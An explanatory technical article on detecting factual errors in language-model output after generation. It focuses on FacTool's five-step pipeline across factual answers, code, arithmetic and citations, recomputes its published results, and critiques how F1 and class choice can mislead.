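# Checking the output of language models for factual errors after generation: FacTool and other general-purpose detectors

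## Checking a model's output after it is written

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. A model may give the wrong year for an event, multiply incorrectly, or cite a paper that does not exist. A post-hoc checker examines the finished text and labels it, or parts of it, as true or false. Many checkers need only the model's text, so people can use them with models they did not build and cannot change.

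A task-agnostic checker handles many kinds of output without separate training for each, though its prompts and tools may differ by task. FacTool, an early example (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023), runs the same five steps on factual answers, program code, arithmetic and citations.

### What counts as an error

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) use an example to show that whether a model's output counts as an error depends on what it is checked against. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would object to the reply because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on open questions would accept it because it is true.

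Researchers call text *faithful* when a supplied source supports it and *factual* when it agrees with the world, and a sentence can be one without the other. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article never gave the year, so the date was factual but not faithful. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a politician who does not exist.

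In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, over 90% of the details that models had added from outside the article were wrong. A checker for summarisers like those could flag every unsupported addition and rarely flag a true one. This works poorly when the additions are mostly right. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines automatic labels that are meant to measure whether an answer is true but test whether it agrees with a reference text. In one experiment, such labels wrongly marked 52.9% of the correct answers as hallucinations. Removing the extra detail from the answers reduced this to 23.2%.

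"Hallucination" is the usual word for both kinds of disagreement, which makes it ambiguous. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves it for text that conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data. A factual error is a claim that is false about the world, so a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data makes a factual error without hallucinating in this sense. A checker that only compares text with a supplied document detects missing support, which is not the same as factual error because the document can be wrong.

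### Why a long answer is hard to check

An open question can have many correct answers, so there is no single reference answer to check a model's output against. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the main obstacles to automatic evaluation. Chern and colleagues add that the claims in the text are not marked and have no evidence attached. A checker must therefore find the claims before it can judge them. A three-paragraph reply about the history of a bridge, for example, might contain thirty checkable claims mixed with opinions and polite filler.

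Most earlier checkers started with a given claim or source. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 short claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. A system then had to find evidence in Wikipedia and decide whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was not enough to tell. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes FactCC, which compares one sentence of a summary with the news article it summarizes. FactCC was trained on about a million examples made from news sentences, half of them falsified by changes such as swapping a name or number or inserting a "not". *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes QAGS, which generates questions from a summary, answers each from both the summary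 and the article, and compares the answers. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) starts with only a passage. The system writes search queries about the passage, looks for disagreement between the passage and the web pages it finds, and rewrites the passage to match the pages.

These checkers did not transfer well between tasks. Kryściński and colleagues trained a classifier on FEVER's claims and tested it on summary sentences, where it reached 52% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%). FactCC, trained on altered news text, reached 74%. Even within news summarization, QAGS scores correlated with human judgments at 0.55 on one collection but 0.17 on another, where the summaries paraphrase more freely. The term "task-agnostic" was a reaction to this problem. RARR had already partly addressed it by using nearly the same prompts for factual answers, chains of reasoning and dialogue. FacTool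 mainly added evidence other than web pages, such as the result of running a piece of code.

### Splitting, gathering evidence, judging

Most checkers for long text split the response into claims, gather evidence for each claim, and judge the claim against the evidence. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes splitting as the foundation of FacTool and two other systems, FActScore and SAFE. The fact-checking pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) still has these three stages.

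A claim is the smallest unit that the checker judges. In prose it is a short statement; elsewhere it may be a calculation, a citation or a block of code. Current models are good at splitting encyclopedic prose into claims (decomposition). For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. They found one claim that misstated the response and another 13 that made no sense on their own. Claims need to make sense on their own because nobody can search for "she won it twice" without knowing who "she" is.

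The splitter's misstatements are rare but can do real damage. If it turns a false statement into a true one, as *DecMetrics* warns, the checker approves something the model never wrote. Liu and colleagues also insist that the splitter preserve hedges, so that "X is likely true" does not become "X is true".

When a checker searches for evidence, the wording of the query affects what it finds. Gao and colleagues tested a passage stating that California produces the most peaches of any American state. A search for the sentence itself turned up an article that repeated it. A search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. Neither search establishes which article is right, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a claim supported by a source may still be false.

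The next step is to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The last case is more common than it looks. For example, "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to answer "not enough information". Some checkers do not have this option. *Stick to What You Know* uses a verifier with two labels, "supported" and "not supported", for one purpose, and a verifier with a third label, "not known", for another. A verifier with only two labels can give a true claim about an obscure subject the same label as a false claim.

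One reason to tolerate this is that an empty search result may be the only sign of a fabrication. *HAD* (2025) separates fabrications, such as a person or product that does not exist, from claims that contradict established facts. Nobody publishes refutations of an imaginary person, so a checker that passes claims when its search finds nothing may miss the error.

### Where the evidence comes from

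A checker can look for evidence in three places: outside tools, a supplied document, and the model itself.

Outside tools include search engines, code interpreters and indexes of scientific papers. They provide facts that no model has learned, but they also introduce noise. In one case, RARR checked a correct statement that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, a channel that carries reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV.

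When a document such as an article or a contract is supplied, the checker only has to determine whether the document supports the claim, and does not need to search for evidence. Kryściński and colleagues note that agreement with the document does not guarantee that the document is true.

The easiest source to check against is the model itself. In a self-check, a model judges a text from its own knowledge, without outside evidence. Other methods ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible error. SelfCheckGPT works this way, and *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that such sampling multiplies the computation needed for generation. That paper also lists methods that read the model's internal activations or word probabilities, which many commercial services do not expose. All of these methods can miss a falsehood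 that the model has learned firmly, because the model may repeat it every time.

### Measuring how well a checker works

The base rate is the share of claims that are false before any checking. If a hypothetical checker judges 100 claims and 20 of them are false, the base rate is 20%.

| | Checker flags as false | Checker passes as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false | 10 | 10 (misses) | 20 |
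| Claims that are true | 5 (false alarms) | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Suppose a text contains 20 false claims and a checker flags 15 claims, 10 of which are false. *Error recall* is the share of all false claims that the checker flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. *Flag precision* is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 10 of 15, or 67%. Either measure is easy to inflate on its own. A checker that flags every claim has perfect error recall, but its flag precision is only the base rate, the share of all claims that are false.

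F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the invented checker that comes to 57%. Its plain accuracy is much higher, at 85%, but a checker that passes every claim would score 80%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of true claims passed (75 of 80) and the share of false claims flagged (10 of 20). The invented checker scores 72% on this measure, compared with 50% for passing every claim.

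Some detectors give each claim a suspicion score and leave the cut-off to the user. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. The table's 20 false and 80 true claims form 1,600 such pairs; if the false claim scores higher in 1,280 of them, with no ties, AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC covers all cut-offs, it does not show how many errors the detector will miss at the one a user picks.

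All the precision, recall and F1 figures so far treat "false" as the class to be found, but many papers, including Chern and colleagues', treat "true" as that class. On the same table, recall then becomes 75 of 80 (94%), precision becomes 75 of 85 (88%), and F1 rises from 57% to 91%, although the verdicts are identical and half the errors still get through. A checker that passes every claim would score an F1 of 89%. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* states the general rule that F1 depends on which class is called positive. Balanced accuracy is the same whichever class is chosen. Precision and F1 also change with the base rate, as *ESR Essentials* points out, so figures from two test sets may not be comparable even when the class is the same.

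Which class a paper treats as positive changes the meaning of "false positive" as well as the scores. In Chern and colleagues' paper, a false positive is a false claim that the checker passed (a miss). In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, it is a correct answer marked as a hallucination (a false alarm). The survey of factuality research by Wang and colleagues quotes an F1 of 0.63 at identifying false claims for a verifier that used GPT-4 and Google search. That verifier could be better than one with a reported F1 of 0.9 for true claims.

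### Scores per claim and scores per response

Readers often want to know whether a whole answer is safe to use, which requires a rule for combining the verdicts on its claims. For factual answers, Chern and colleagues count an answer as false if any claim in it is false. In their 50 ChatGPT answers, 56 of the 233 claims (24%) were false. These were spread over 27 answers, so 54% of the answers counted as false.

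The checker's mistakes add up in a similar way. Suppose the hypothetical checker's mistakes are independent of one another. It wrongly flags about 6% of true claims, so it has a 28% chance of flagging something in an entirely true answer of five claims. It catches 50% of false claims, so it has a 75% chance of catching at least one in an answer that contains two. It may also flag a bad answer because of a false alarm on a true claim, and scoring per response counts that as a success.

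FActScore reports the share of true claims in a response instead of applying the all-or-nothing rule. The drawback is that it gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong middle initial.

For mathematics, Chern and colleagues labeled each response by whether its final answer was correct. Of their 100 solutions, 53 were wrong, as were 38 of the 284 calculations extracted from them. The 38 wrong calculations could appear in at most 38 solutions, so at least 15 solutions reached a wrong answer with no wrong calculation among the extracted claims. Even a checker that judged every calculation correctly would have no basis for flagging those solutions.

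## How FacTool checks four kinds of output

Chern and colleagues call a claim factual if evidence supports it "under specific rules". They use this broader definition because FactCC's method of comparing a claim with a trusted text does not work for a computer program or a calculation. A claim can be a sentence, a calculation or a piece of code. The rule for a sentence might be agreement with Wikipedia, while the rule for a calculation is ordinary arithmetic.

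"Factual" means something different in each task. A program counts as factual if it runs and does what the user asked. A citation counts as factual if it gives the title, authors and year of a real paper, even if that paper has nothing to do with the sentence that cites it. Chern and colleagues left it to later work to assess whether a citation is suitable.

### The five steps

FacTool follows the same five steps for every kind of output. The paper's simplest example is the calculation 30/3 = 10, from a worked solution to a math problem.

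1. *Claim extraction.* ChatGPT reads the solution and copies out each calculation together with its stated answer, here "30/3" and "10".
2. *Query generation.* A language model turns the claim into something a tool can process. Here it writes a line of Python, `print(round(30/3, 7) == 10)`.
3. *Tool querying.* FacTool runs the line in a Python interpreter.
4. *Evidence collection.* FacTool stores the output, "True".
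5. *Agreement verification.* FacTool compares the claim with the evidence and labels the claim true or false.

None of this requires training a model. ChatGPT or GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model at the time, carries out the steps that need a language model, using prompts written by Chern and colleagues. In their experiments, ChatGPT extracted all the claims. It cost less than GPT-4, and its claims resembled those of human annotators about as closely as GPT-4's did.

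### Factual answers

For factual answers, FacTool prompts a language model to extract every claim that a person could verify. Each claim must have fewer than 15 words and make sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns. One of the prompt's two worked examples splits a three-sentence report on the tennis player Tomas Berdych into seven claims, some of which overlap. One claim is that Berdych reached the Monte Carlo Masters final, and another is that he reached it for the first time. The overlap helps to locate errors, because if he had played in an earlier final there, only the second claim would be false. But if he had lost in the semi-final, both would be false, and a single mistake would count twice in any per-claim score.

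The model then writes two search queries for each claim. The prompt specifies "skeptical" queries, and its examples leave out the detail in doubt. For the claim that Bill Gates is the CEO of Twitter, the queries are "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter". This lowers the risk of finding pages that just repeat the claim, as in Gao and colleagues' peach example. The queries do not always follow the examples. In Chern and colleagues' usage guide for the software, one of the two queries for the claim "Graham Neubig is a professor at MIT" is "Is Graham Neubig a professor at MIT?"

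FacTool sends the queries to Serper, a service that returns Google results in machine-readable form. It uses only the snippets on the results page and does not open the pages behind them. *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a copy of FacTool's source code on the developer site Hugging Face, contains the selection rules. If Google shows an answer box, the highlighted answer above the ordinary results, FacTool keeps its text and discards everything else for that query. Otherwise it keeps up to five snippets. The two queries for a claim can therefore produce as many as ten snippets or as few as two, and those two snippets may be identical. For a claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, both queries returned the same passage about a tea garden in San Francisco.

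In the last step, ChatGPT or GPT-4 receives the claim and the snippets. It writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict, and describes and corrects any error. One of the paper's examples is the claim "Argentina has not won the World Cup since 1986", which was true until December 2022. The search returned several snippets that listed a win in 2022 and an older one that gave 1986 as Argentina's last win. GPT-4 relied on the newer snippets and correctly labeled the claim false.

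The last prompt does not quite match the definition of factuality, which requires evidence to support a claim. The prompt instead tells the model to look for errors and adds that it "could reference the provided evidences if needed". The model needs multiple pieces of evidence to call a claim false but not to call it true, and it has no third verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and the prompt's wording makes it more likely to pass the claim. This makes the check weak at catching invented people and products.

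The copy of the code on Hugging Face also appears to have a serious bug. When a user submits a response, the program puts the snippets for all its claims into one long list, then pairs the first claim with the first snippet, the second with the second, and so on. If the searches for the first claim return ten snippets, the model checks each of the first ten claims against a single snippet about the first claim. A separate routine, for datasets with human-labeled claims, keeps each claim with all its own snippets. The examples in the paper show several snippets per claim, so the published scores probably come from that routine. Anyone who ran this version on new text would have had a much weaker checker than the paper describes.

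### Program code

For code, the claim is the whole program, which FacTool copies from the code block in the response. The model then writes two kinds of "query": three function calls to use as test inputs, and three complete solutions to the user's problem. It writes both from the user's request, without seeing the response that FacTool is checking.

FacTool runs the response's program and the three generated solutions on each of the three inputs. Because the correct outputs aren't supplied, FacTool treats the output that most of the generated solutions produce for each input as correct. The response passes only if its program produces that output for all three inputs.

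The paper illustrates this with a problem from HumanEval, a collection of 164 programming exercises with tests. The task is to count how many times the digit 7 appears in the numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. ChatGPT's program counted the numbers that contain a 7, so it counted 77 once instead of twice. Chern and colleagues ran FacTool on this program twice, once using GPT-4 to generate inputs and solutions and once using ChatGPT.

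| Model used by FacTool | Input n | Outputs of the three generated solutions | Output of the program under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 150 | 4, 4, 4 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 200 | 5, 5, 6 | 5 |

With GPT-4, all three generated solutions were correct on these inputs, so FacTool flagged the program. With ChatGPT, two of the three solutions contained the same mistake as the program under test, so the majority answer was wrong and FacTool passed the program.

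Running a program in the Python interpreter shows what the program outputs, but not whether the user wanted that output. FacTool gets that information only from the generated solutions. The evidence in this task is therefore a set of other answers from a language model, which FacTool compares using the interpreter.

A little arithmetic shows when such a vote helps. Take an input on which the program under test gives a wrong output, and suppose that each generated solution independently has a chance q of giving the same wrong output. The program gets past that input if at least two of the three solutions agree with it, which has probability

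3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

If q is 0.2, the wrong program passes about 10% of the time. If q is 0.7, it passes 78% of the time. Voting is better than a single comparison at catching mistakes the model makes rarely, but worse at catching mistakes it makes often.

It is also generous to assume independence when similar models write the response and the solutions. In an example from the usage guide by Chern and colleagues, FacTool checks a function that counts triples of numbers. The response and all three generated solutions agree on all three inputs, and FacTool passes the function. But one of the solutions is the response's code without the final print line, and the other two differ from the response only in where their loops stop.

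The result also depends on the test inputs, because a wrong program passes if none of the three inputs reveals its mistake. In the digit-counting problem, the input 50 could not reveal the mistake, because no number below 50 that is divisible by 11 or 13 contains a 7.

The vote can also cause false alarms. In the source code on Hugging Face, the response must match at least two of the three generated outputs for each input. If all three outputs differ, even a correct response fails. If one of the generated solutions crashes, FacTool ignores it, and the response must match both of the others. Each run also has a limit of a tenth of a second, so a correct but slow program fails.

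### Arithmetic

In arithmetic, by contrast, running Python code is enough to check a calculation. FacTool prompts the model to extract operations between known numbers, leaving out variables and units. The model then writes a line of Python for each calculation, as it did for 30/3 = 10.

The usage guide by Chern and colleagues has a longer example. A man named Stephen orders groceries for $7,023,116 and pays a 25% fee, $3 for delivery and a $4 tip. The response gives the fee as $1,755,779 and the total as $8,779,902. FacTool extracts these two calculations and runs a line of Python for each. The first prints "True" and the second "False", because the correct total is $8,778,902, which is $1,000 less than the response gave. Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on similar problems, which are school exercises with larger numbers put in.

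The model writes a new comparison for each check and sets the tolerance for rounding in it, so whether a rounded answer passes can vary from one check to the next. Among the examples in the paper by Chern and colleagues, one comparison rounds to seven decimal places, another accepts any difference below 0.01, and another requires an exact match.

FacTool also does not check whether a calculation was the right one to make. If the response had left out Stephen's tip and added up the rest correctly, both lines would have printed "True".

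### Citations

To check a literature review, FacTool uses ChatGPT to extract the title, authors and year of each cited work. The title serves as the search query, so no model is needed to generate one. FacTool searches for it in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic publications, and takes the first result. Chern and colleagues assume that if a paper exists, it will come first in a search for its title.

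FacTool then compares the citation with that result. According to the paper, the title and the year must match exactly, apart from capitalization. A language model compares the authors, since the same person may appear as "J. Devlin" in one list and "Jacob Devlin" in another. Every surname in the citation must appear in Google Scholar's list, but the citation may leave some authors out. In one of the paper's examples, a response cites *BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding* with its four authors and the year 2018, and the citation passes. Another response attributes *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* to Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019. FacTool flags that citation because both the authors and the year are wrong.

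The assumption about the first result is the weak point, as an example in the usage guide by Chern and colleagues happens to show. A response about machine learning cites four works, and FacTool flags all four. It is clearly right to flag *Machine Learning: Trends, Perspectives, and Prospects*, which the response attributes to Kamber and Pei, 2012. Google Scholar returned the actual article, by Jordan and Mitchell, from 2015. The response also cites *Data Mining: Concepts and Techniques* by Han, Kamber and Pei, 2011, a real textbook whose third edition came out that year. But the first result for this citation was a similarly titled 2013 work by S. Agarwal, so FacTool marked the title, authors and year as wrong. Its output gives users no direct way to tell a failed lookup like this from an invented reference.

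### From claims to a whole response

FacTool combines its verdicts by the all-or-nothing rule, so one wrong calculation was enough for it to judge the whole grocery solution false, although half the calculations were right. It treats a program as a single claim, so its verdict on that claim is also its verdict on the response.

The rule has to cover claims that have no verdict. In their experiments, Chern and colleagues reran items when the models returned output in the wrong format, which happened often. For factual answers, the source code on Hugging Face counts a claim as true if the model returns no usable verdict on it. An answer also passes if the extraction step finds no claims in it. A user who sees only the verdict on the response cannot tell whether FacTool checked everything and found no errors or checked nothing.

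### How task-agnostic FacTool is

The four tasks follow the same sequence, but they fill in each step differently.

| | Factual answers | Code | Arithmetic | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Statement of under 15 words | Whole program | Calculation and its answer | Title, authors and year |
| Query | Two web searches | Three test inputs and three solutions | Line of Python | The title |
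| Evidence | Google snippets | Outputs of the generated solutions | "True" or "False" from Python | First Google Scholar result |
| Decision | A model's judgment | Majority vote | The Python comparison | Text matching, plus a model's judgment of the authors |

Some of the steps fit code and arithmetic only loosely. In code, a "query" can be an entire program. In arithmetic, the line of Python already contains the comparison, so the verification step only reads the result.

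FacTool also handles missing evidence differently across the four tasks. A citation fails if Google Scholar's first result is a different work, and a program fails if the generated solutions disagree with one another, but a factual claim with no relevant search results will probably pass. The shared sequence doesn't determine these choices, which affect the balance between missed errors and false alarms.

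The software has the same structure, with four separate pipelines in the source code on Hugging Face. The user has to tell FacTool which task to run, and for code also which function to test. This is awkward when a response mixes several kinds of claim. For example, a chatbot might explain how vaccines work, cite two papers and calculate an infection rate. If the user labels this as a factual answer, FacTool may search Google to check the calculation instead of running it in Python. If the user labels it as mathematics, FacTool ignores the explanation and both papers.

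Still, FacTool is more general than trained checkers such as FactCC, because adapting it to a new task takes new prompts and some programming but no training data. Chern and colleagues argue that developers can adapt claim extraction just by defining what counts as a claim. That seems right for extraction, but developers still need a source of evidence and a rule for using it. The five-step plan and the models that carry it out can fairly be called "task-agnostic", but the term is misleading if it suggests that FacTool can give a sensible verdict on an unfamiliar kind of text without being adapted.

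A fifth task, such as checking references to court cases, would need its own version of every row in the table. A developer would have to decide what counts as a claim, perhaps the name of the case, the court, the year and what the court decided. The name could serve as the query, and a database of judgments as the tool. The decision rule would be harder to write. Names and years can be matched as text, but a model would have to read the judgment to tell whether the response describes the decision correctly. To test the checker, the developer would also need references that people had already labeled as right or wrong, because good results on arithmetic are no evidence that the legal version works.

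Ecosyste.ms' *GAIR-NLP/factool issues and pull requests*, a list of the project's bug reports and proposed changes, includes separate additions for summaries of medical documents and for questions to a lawyer. The legal one is titled "add law counsel qa pipeline", so its author seems to have thought that the four existing kinds of output were not enough.

Adapting FacTool to a new task takes much less work when the task resembles one it already handles. The code on Hugging Face lets a user replace Google with a private collection of texts when checking factual answers. FacTool then retrieves the two entries closest in meaning to each query, and the prompts for extracting and judging claims stay the same. A hospital could use this to check answers against its own guidelines without writing a new pipeline. For some other tasks, it is hard to find any suitable tool. A developer could easily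 split a translated poem into lines, but no database or interpreter returns the correct translation of a line.

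## What FacTool caught and missed in its own tests

Chern and colleagues tested FacTool only on responses written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered 50 factual questions from sources such as Quora and TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. It wrote programs for the 164 HumanEval exercises from the instructions alone, without the sample inputs and outputs. It also answered 100 math problems from GSM-Hard, the set of school exercises with larger numbers put in. For the literature reviews, Chern and colleagues created 100 prompts in computer science, business, law, medicine and physics, each asking for at least one citation.

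| | Responses | Wrong responses | Claims | False claims | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 50 | 27 | 233 | 56 | 24% |
| Programs | 164 | 55 | 164 | 55 | 34% |
| Math solutions | 100 | 53 | 284 | 38 | 13% |
| Literature reviews | 100 | 90 | 186 | 153 | 82% |

For comparison, Chern and colleagues ran two self-checks in which ChatGPT or GPT-4 looked for errors without tools, explained and corrected any it found, and gave a verdict. One version gave the model three worked examples first, and the other gave none. Chern and colleagues describe this as a test of whether a model can find its own errors, but that is true only of ChatGPT, since GPT-4 was checking another model's text.

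With GPT-4, FacTool had the highest F1 per claim in all four tasks: 89.1% on factual answers, 92.1% on programs, 99.0% on calculations and 95.2% on citations. But these scores treat "true" as the positive class, so they mostly measure how well a checker recognizes true claims. The number of errors FacTool caught has to be calculated from the published precision and recall.

### Factual answers

For factual answers, FacTool with GPT-4 had a published recall of 85.31% and a precision of 93.21%.

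1. The test set has 177 true claims, and 85.31% of 177 is 151. FacTool therefore passed 151 true claims and flagged the other 26.
2. Those 151 claims were 93.21% of everything FacTool passed, so it passed 162 claims in all, 11 of them false.
3. The set has 56 false claims, so FacTool caught 45.

This gives 151 + 45 = 196 correct verdicts out of 233, or 84.12%, which matches the published accuracy. The same method works for the other checkers.

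| Checker | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims flagged (of 177) | Error recall | Flag precision | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT self-check, no examples | 16 | 17 | 29% | 48% | 84.9% |
| ChatGPT self-check, three examples | 18 | 33 | 32% | 35% | 80.2% |
| FacTool with ChatGPT | 43 | 47 | 77% | 48% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 self-check, no examples | 30 | 27 | 54% | 53% | 85.0% |
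| GPT-4 self-check, three examples | 34 | 25 | 61% | 58% | 86.6% |
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 45 | 26 | 80% | 63% | 89.1% |

FacTool with ChatGPT caught 43 of the 56 false claims, while ChatGPT's self-check caught only 16. The self-check still has the higher published F1, and Chern and colleagues report that it outperforms FacTool, so F1 is a poor guide to error detection here. FacTool is the better choice for finding errors, but it also raised 30 more false alarms, so someone who mainly wants to avoid bothering the reader might prefer the self-check.

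A checker that passes every claim scores even better than both. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) includes this baseline in a later comparison of checkers on the same 233 claims. Its F1 is 0.86, higher than that of four of the six checkers in the table, although it catches no false claims. *EAVer* (2026) avoids this problem by separately reporting a "false support rate", the share of false claims that a checker passes as true. This rate is 20% for FacTool with GPT-4 and 71% for ChatGPT's self-check without examples.

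Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 inside FacTool cut false alarms from 47 to 26 but raised the number of errors caught only from 43 to 45. Chern and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's weak results mainly to faulty reasoning about good evidence, and their examples support this. For the claim that the modern fortune cookie is an American invention, the search returned a passage crediting a man in San Francisco. ChatGPT repeated the passage but concluded that the claim was false. It also flagged the claim that Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice because the claim didn't mention that she was the first Latina on the court.

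GPT-4 made mistakes of this kind too. It marked the claim "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn" as true, although one snippet gave Jupiter's density as 1.33 grams per cubic centimeter and Saturn's as 0.687, and another named Saturn as the least dense planet. GPT-4 wrote that both snippets supported the claim. A better search would not have helped, because these snippets already showed that the claim was false.

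Another failure involved conflicting evidence. For the claim that Jupiter's density is 1.33 grams per cubic centimeter, the search returned both 1.33 and 1.326. GPT-4 described the difference as minimal and possibly due to rounding, but still flagged the claim.

It is not obvious how strict a checker should be about rounding, and the labels don't provide a clear standard. Chern and colleagues counted the density claim as true, but they counted the claim that the digital artwork *Everydays: The First 5000 Days* sold for $69 million as false because the price was $69.3 million. FacTool also flagged that claim, which Chern and colleagues present as a success in checking precise statistics. A checker that treated rounding consistently would have got one of the two claims wrong.

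Vague claims cause a similar difficulty. FacTool marked "Fortune cookies are enjoyed by people all over the world" as true, on the grounds that factories make three billion a year and Americans eat most, but not all, of them. Chern and colleagues had labeled the claim false, so this counts as a miss. They acknowledge that the claim is ambiguous and that the right label depends on how it is interpreted.

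### From false claims to bad answers

At the level of whole answers, FacTool with GPT-4 flagged 25 of the 27 that contained a false claim and 9 of the 23 that were entirely true. A reader who discarded every flagged answer would keep 16, of which 14 were entirely true. Correcting only the flagged claims instead would leave all 11 missed errors in place.

GPT-4's self-check without examples had the second-best F1 on whole answers, at 65.7%, but it passed 44 of the 50 answers and caught only 5 of the 27 that contained errors. A checker that passed all 50 would have scored 63.0%.

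The same self-check flagged 57 claims when it judged them one at a time, but it flagged only 6 answers. The average answer had fewer than five claims, so 57 flagged claims are unlikely to fit into 6 answers. The self-check almost certainly judged whole answers in a separate pass, whereas FacTool combined its verdicts on the claims. The answer-level comparison is therefore partly between two ways of reaching a verdict, and not just between using tools and not using them.

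### The other three tasks

The table below gives the recomputed counts for GPT-4 on the other tasks. The self-check is the version with three examples.

| | FacTool: errors caught | FacTool: false alarms | Self-check: errors caught | Self-check: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 38 of 38 | 5 of 246 | 25 of 38 | 8 of 246 |
| Whole math solutions | 33 of 53 | 2 of 47 | 23 of 53 | 5 of 47 |
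| Citations | 153 of 153 | 3 of 33 | 52 of 148 | 4 of 33 |
| Whole literature reviews | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 42 of 90 | 3 of 10 |
| Programs | 41 of 53 | 6 of 111 | 20 of 53 | 4 of 111 |

In mathematics, FacTool with GPT-4 caught all 38 wrong calculations but passed 20 of the 53 wrong solutions, because it does not check the reasoning. A stronger model does not remove this limit, since FacTool did about as well with ChatGPT, catching 37 of the wrong calculations and passing 19 of the wrong solutions.

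In an example from Chern and colleagues, FacTool passed a wrong answer from ChatGPT because every multiplication in the solution was right. In the problem, Kylar wants to buy 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. The correct total is $21,459,061. ChatGPT set up an equation for the discount, then assumed without reason that the total was 5,364,765 × 5. It solved the equation correctly and got $26,823,825, the price with no discount.

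Some of the checks recorded for this case also tested almost nothing. The model had been told to leave out variables, but six of the nine "calculations" it extracted contain an x. One is "5x = 5x", and another is "2x + 16,094,295 = total cost". To check the second, the model wrote code that set x to 5 and the total to 16,094,305, then confirmed that the two sides matched. The match shows little, because the model chose both numbers. Claims like "5x = 5x" still count as true claims correctly passed, which raises the score per claim.

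FacTool's false alarms in mathematics can come from rounding. One solution gave 60,444,034 / 12 as 5,037,002.83, which is correct to two decimal places. The line of Python that the model wrote to check it tested for agreement to within a billionth, so it printed "False".

FacTool's clearest win was on citations. ChatGPT's self-check with three examples caught 13 of the 153 false citations, and GPT-4's caught about a third. (GPT-4's published scores fit a total of 181 citations, not 186, so a few seem to have been left out.) Models that invent a reference evidently also rate it as plausible when they check it. FacTool avoids this problem by looking references up in Google Scholar.

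Flagging every citation would also have caught all 153 false ones, and 82% of the flags would have been correct. FacTool did better because it also passed 30 of the 33 correct citations.

Chern and colleagues describe two of the false alarms. In one, FacTool marked a real paper on MDMA-assisted psychotherapy, with a title of more than twenty words, as having the wrong title. They explain that an abbreviation in either the citation or the search result can prevent an exact match. In the other, FacTool rejected a correct list of six authors for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. With ChatGPT as the judge, false alarms rose from three to five.

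The paper's data table lists 109 correct programs and 55 wrong ones, but the reported scores imply 111 and 53. FacTool's recall with GPT-4 was 94.59%, which matches 105 out of 111 programs. Out of 109, 103 would give 94.50% and 104 would give 95.41%. The recall of the other five checkers also fits 111. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

On those totals, FacTool accepted 12 of the 53 wrong programs as correct when it used GPT-4, and 24 when it used ChatGPT. The choice of model matters much more here than in mathematics, as one would expect when the evidence consists of programs the model has written. ChatGPT's self-check caught only 2 of the 53, with or without examples.

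Chern and colleagues trace the misses to two causes, one of which is that the test inputs are sometimes too narrow. One exercise asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and ChatGPT's function ignored capital letters. The model tested it on "encyclopedia", "rhythm" and "beautiful", none of which contains a capital. Most of the generated solutions handled capitals properly, so a word such as "Apple" would have exposed the mistake.

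In other cases the inputs are good but the solutions are wrong. In another exercise, the program must write a number in binary with the letters "db" at each end, so that 0 becomes "db0db". ChatGPT's program returned "dbdb" for 0, leaving out the digit. FacTool tried 0 as an input, but all three generated solutions made the same mistake, so the vote was unanimous and FacTool passed the program.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

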